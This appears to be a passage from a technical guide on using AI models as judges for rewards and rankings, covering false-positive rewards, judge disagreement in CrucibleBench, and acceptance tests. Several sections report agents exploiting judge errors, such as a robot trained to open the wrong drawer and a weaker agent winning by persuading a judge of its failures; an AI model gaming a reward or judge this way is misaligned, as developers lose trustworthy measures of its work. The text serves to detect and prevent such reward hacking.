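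A developer comparing only scores would have concluded that the two requests were interchangeable. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that wording matters less when many kinds of play can produce a good result, as on the score task. The oracle task has a much narrower definition of success, so a slightly different reward can lead the agent to a different strategy.

The result doesn't show that the reworded judge was more accurate. It also doesn't test the truthfulness instruction, which is in the system prompt rather than the request.

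### False positives in rewards from images

Most studies of how a judge's errors affect training use robots or games with images. They count false positives, which are rewards for failures. An invented event can cause a false positive, but so can a misread event or a badly chosen standard of success.

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target while randomly changing some of its rewards. The arm still learned the task when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as more of its failures were rewarded.

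Random errors did serious damage here because successes are rare early in training. If the arm reaches the target on 1% of steps and one failed step in ten earns a false reward, about 91% of all rewards are false. Reaching the target still earns ten times as much reward on average as missing it, but the agent has to learn this from mostly false rewards. Errors that only withhold rewards leave the agent with fewer rewarded successes, but all of them are real.

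In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference in games. They gave one agent a perfect reward with some of its locations removed, and another the same reward with small false rewards added elsewhere. The false rewards did more harm than the missing ones.

They also tested rewards from vision-language models, which process images and text. These models scored how closely the agent's behaviour matched an instruction, using numerical representations of both, instead of writing reports. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent should fetch a key and leave the room, but it earned rewards even for falling off cliffs. The table compares scores for agents with different sources of extra reward.

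| Extra reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploring new situations | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Model compares the current frame with the instruction | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Model compares changes during play with the instruction | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

The agents would have done as well or better without the models' rewards. To reduce false positives, Huang and colleagues gave a reward only once, and only when the match exceeded a threshold set from known successes. They also reduced the reward for any instruction that the model marked as fulfilled too often. These changes, combined with the exploration reward, raised the score of the better of the two model-based agents to 0.279 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 57.7 in Minigrid. In Crafter, the best result was 13.1, still below the score with no extra reward.

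More recent models make the same type of mistake. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model whether a simulated robot had completed its task. As the robot trained to fit a nut onto a peg, the rewards from the model rose, but the robot never did it. The model often reported success when the robot had only picked up the nut.

Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction before training begins. A person or a script demonstrates the task three to ten times, and each recording is cut off at every possible point to create examples of unfinished attempts. A second model then proposes new instructions, and the system keeps a proposal if it improves this score:

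share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority, but a judge that always answers "no" would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues deal with this by repeating the search from different starting points and keeping the best result. They report that the new instructions led to better learning than other model-based rewards. But the failures in these examples are unfinished successes, so they don't include everything a learning agent might do wrong.

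A stricter threshold can also help. *VLAW* (2026) accepts a run as a success only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 runs labelled by hand, this produced far fewer false positives than asking for yes or no.

A developer can investigate a wrong score by asking the judge to describe what happened. In *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a robot only 2 out of 5 for successfully opening a drawer. The researchers then asked the model to describe the video in detail, to check whether it was hallucinating important events. If the description is correct, the fault is in how the model scored the video, not in how it interpreted it.

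### When real and false successes rise together

A reward can have a serious flaw even when the judge scores successes above failures and the agent succeeds more often after training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that passes both of these common checks but trains a robot to open the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle of three drawers. They compared training on scores from Robometer, a model that judges videos of robots, with training on the simulator's record of success. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

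| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The problem also appeared on a physical robot. Each version was tested in 120 trials. The untrained version opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of them, the version trained with Robometer in 24.2%, and the version trained on the simulator's record in 10.0%.

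Robometer looks accurate because most failures are easy to recognise. Its AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.539, little better than guessing, for separating them from failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure is higher because it includes the many attempts in which the robot opened nothing.

Even a reward that ranks real successes first can make false ones more common. Training of this kind rewards the agent but also penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new frequency of an outcome is proportional to

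old frequency × e^(reward / t),

where a larger t keeps the agent closer to how it played before. The table applies this to a made-up agent that should kill a newt, with t = 0.5. The judge often misreads a hit as a kill.

| Outcome | Frequency before | Average reward | Frequency after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills the newt | 20% | 0.80 | 37.6% |
| Hits the newt and leaves | 15% | 0.75 | 25.5% |
| Never reaches the newt | 65% | 0.20 | 36.8% |

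Kills become more common, as the developer wanted, but so do hits without a kill. Both score far higher than games in which the agent never reached the newt, so they replace those games. Luo and colleagues conclude that an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace.

They also applied this rule to a second task, in which a robot had to stack a particular cube. They predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube in one of three arrangements of the cubes. After training, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The check requires only recordings of the agent before training, and its prediction was correct in all nine of their studies.

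For the same reason, the check can't cover a trick that the untrained agent never performs. For example, NetHack agents that can't yet survive for thousands of turns are unlikely to perform the false Oracle trick.

Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward by rendering each video again with the objects not named in the instruction back in their original places, then scoring the new version. The wrong drawer appeared in its starting position, so the robot got no credit for moving it. With this reward, successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. A developer could try something similar with a game log by removing entries about other monsters before asking whether the player killed the newt.

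### Errors that differ between agents

A ranking can tolerate more error than a reward because it doesn't change an agent's behaviour, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for every agent. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of successes and mistakes 10% of failures for successes. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time gets a reported rate of 50%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time gets 58%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the ranking is still correct.

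Now suppose the weaker agent describes its failures persuasively, and the judge accepts 30% of them. The agent's reported success rate becomes 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 60%, higher than the better agent's.

CrucibleBench (2026) shows how unstable a ranking can be when it depends on a judge. It's a text game with 12 rooms and four computer-controlled characters. Thirteen language models each played 25 games of 50 turns for each of two objectives, such as gaining a character's trust, making 650 games in total. Most of the scoring used the game's state, but two of the score's four components relied heavily on labels from Gemini Flash Lite, a small Google model.

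The project compared these labels with those of a second judge. The two judges agreed 50.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.04, on whether a player's line was a direct attempt to get information relevant to the objective. Agreement ranged from 21.7% for one player model to 84.8% for another, so a single average would not have shown how much the reliability of the scores depended on the player model.

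*Can a MUD evaluate LLMs?* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from third place to ninth when the two components that relied most on the judge were removed. The judge may have favoured it because they belong to the same model family, but the removed components may also have measured skills at which it was better. The paper presents the connection as an observation, not proof of bias. The top models' confidence intervals overlapped, so some changes of place could be due to chance. There were also no human raters, so the comparison can't show which judge was right.

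The judge's labels affected the games as well as the scores, because they changed how much the characters trusted or suspected the player, which could change what happened next. Removing the judge's components from the total score or rescoring the old games with a better judge wouldn't undo this, so fixing the problem would require new games.

Independent researchers did this work in their free time and asked readers to check it. Davisb135 calls it a proof of concept, not a validated benchmark. The work is a good reason to audit a judge separately for each agent, but it is weak evidence about how the 13 models compare.

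### Acceptance tests

For descriptions, the developer should set limits on the rates of invented and missed events before testing, and require the upper end of each rate's 95% interval to fall below its limit. The test set should include empty records and questions with false assumptions. A looser limit is reasonable if every claim comes with a quotation that the reader can look up.

For rankings, the developer needs labelled runs from every agent. Fifty failed runs per agent are usually enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 30% from one of 10%, but not 15% from 10%. The developer should then recalculate the ranking with a second judge, and again without the parts that depend on a judge. If two agents change places, the developer should report them as tied or collect more evidence.

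It is also worth repeating some verdicts, with the same prompt and with small changes to it, to see whether they change. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, 2026) tested judges that check whether an answer follows several instructions, and found that the more accurate judges were not always more consistent.

Rewards need the strictest tests:

1. Before training, collect a few hundred records from the starting agent and use ground truth to sort them into successes and different kinds of failure. Compare the average reward for each group. If a failure scores well above the play it could replace, fix the reward first, even if the judge's overall accuracy is high.
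2. Run a short training session and track the judge's reward, true success and each kind of failure. If the reward rises while success stays flat, the agent is exploiting errors. If success rises, check that no failure is rising with it.
3. Train one agent without the judge and, where possible, another on ground truth. The judge's agent should do better than the first and should not produce noticeably more of any failure than the second.
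4. As training continues, read the records that earn the highest rewards and label a new sample. The agent may have learned to do things that never occurred in the original test set.

The developer should repeat these tests after any change to the prompt, including a rewording that seems to mean the same thing.
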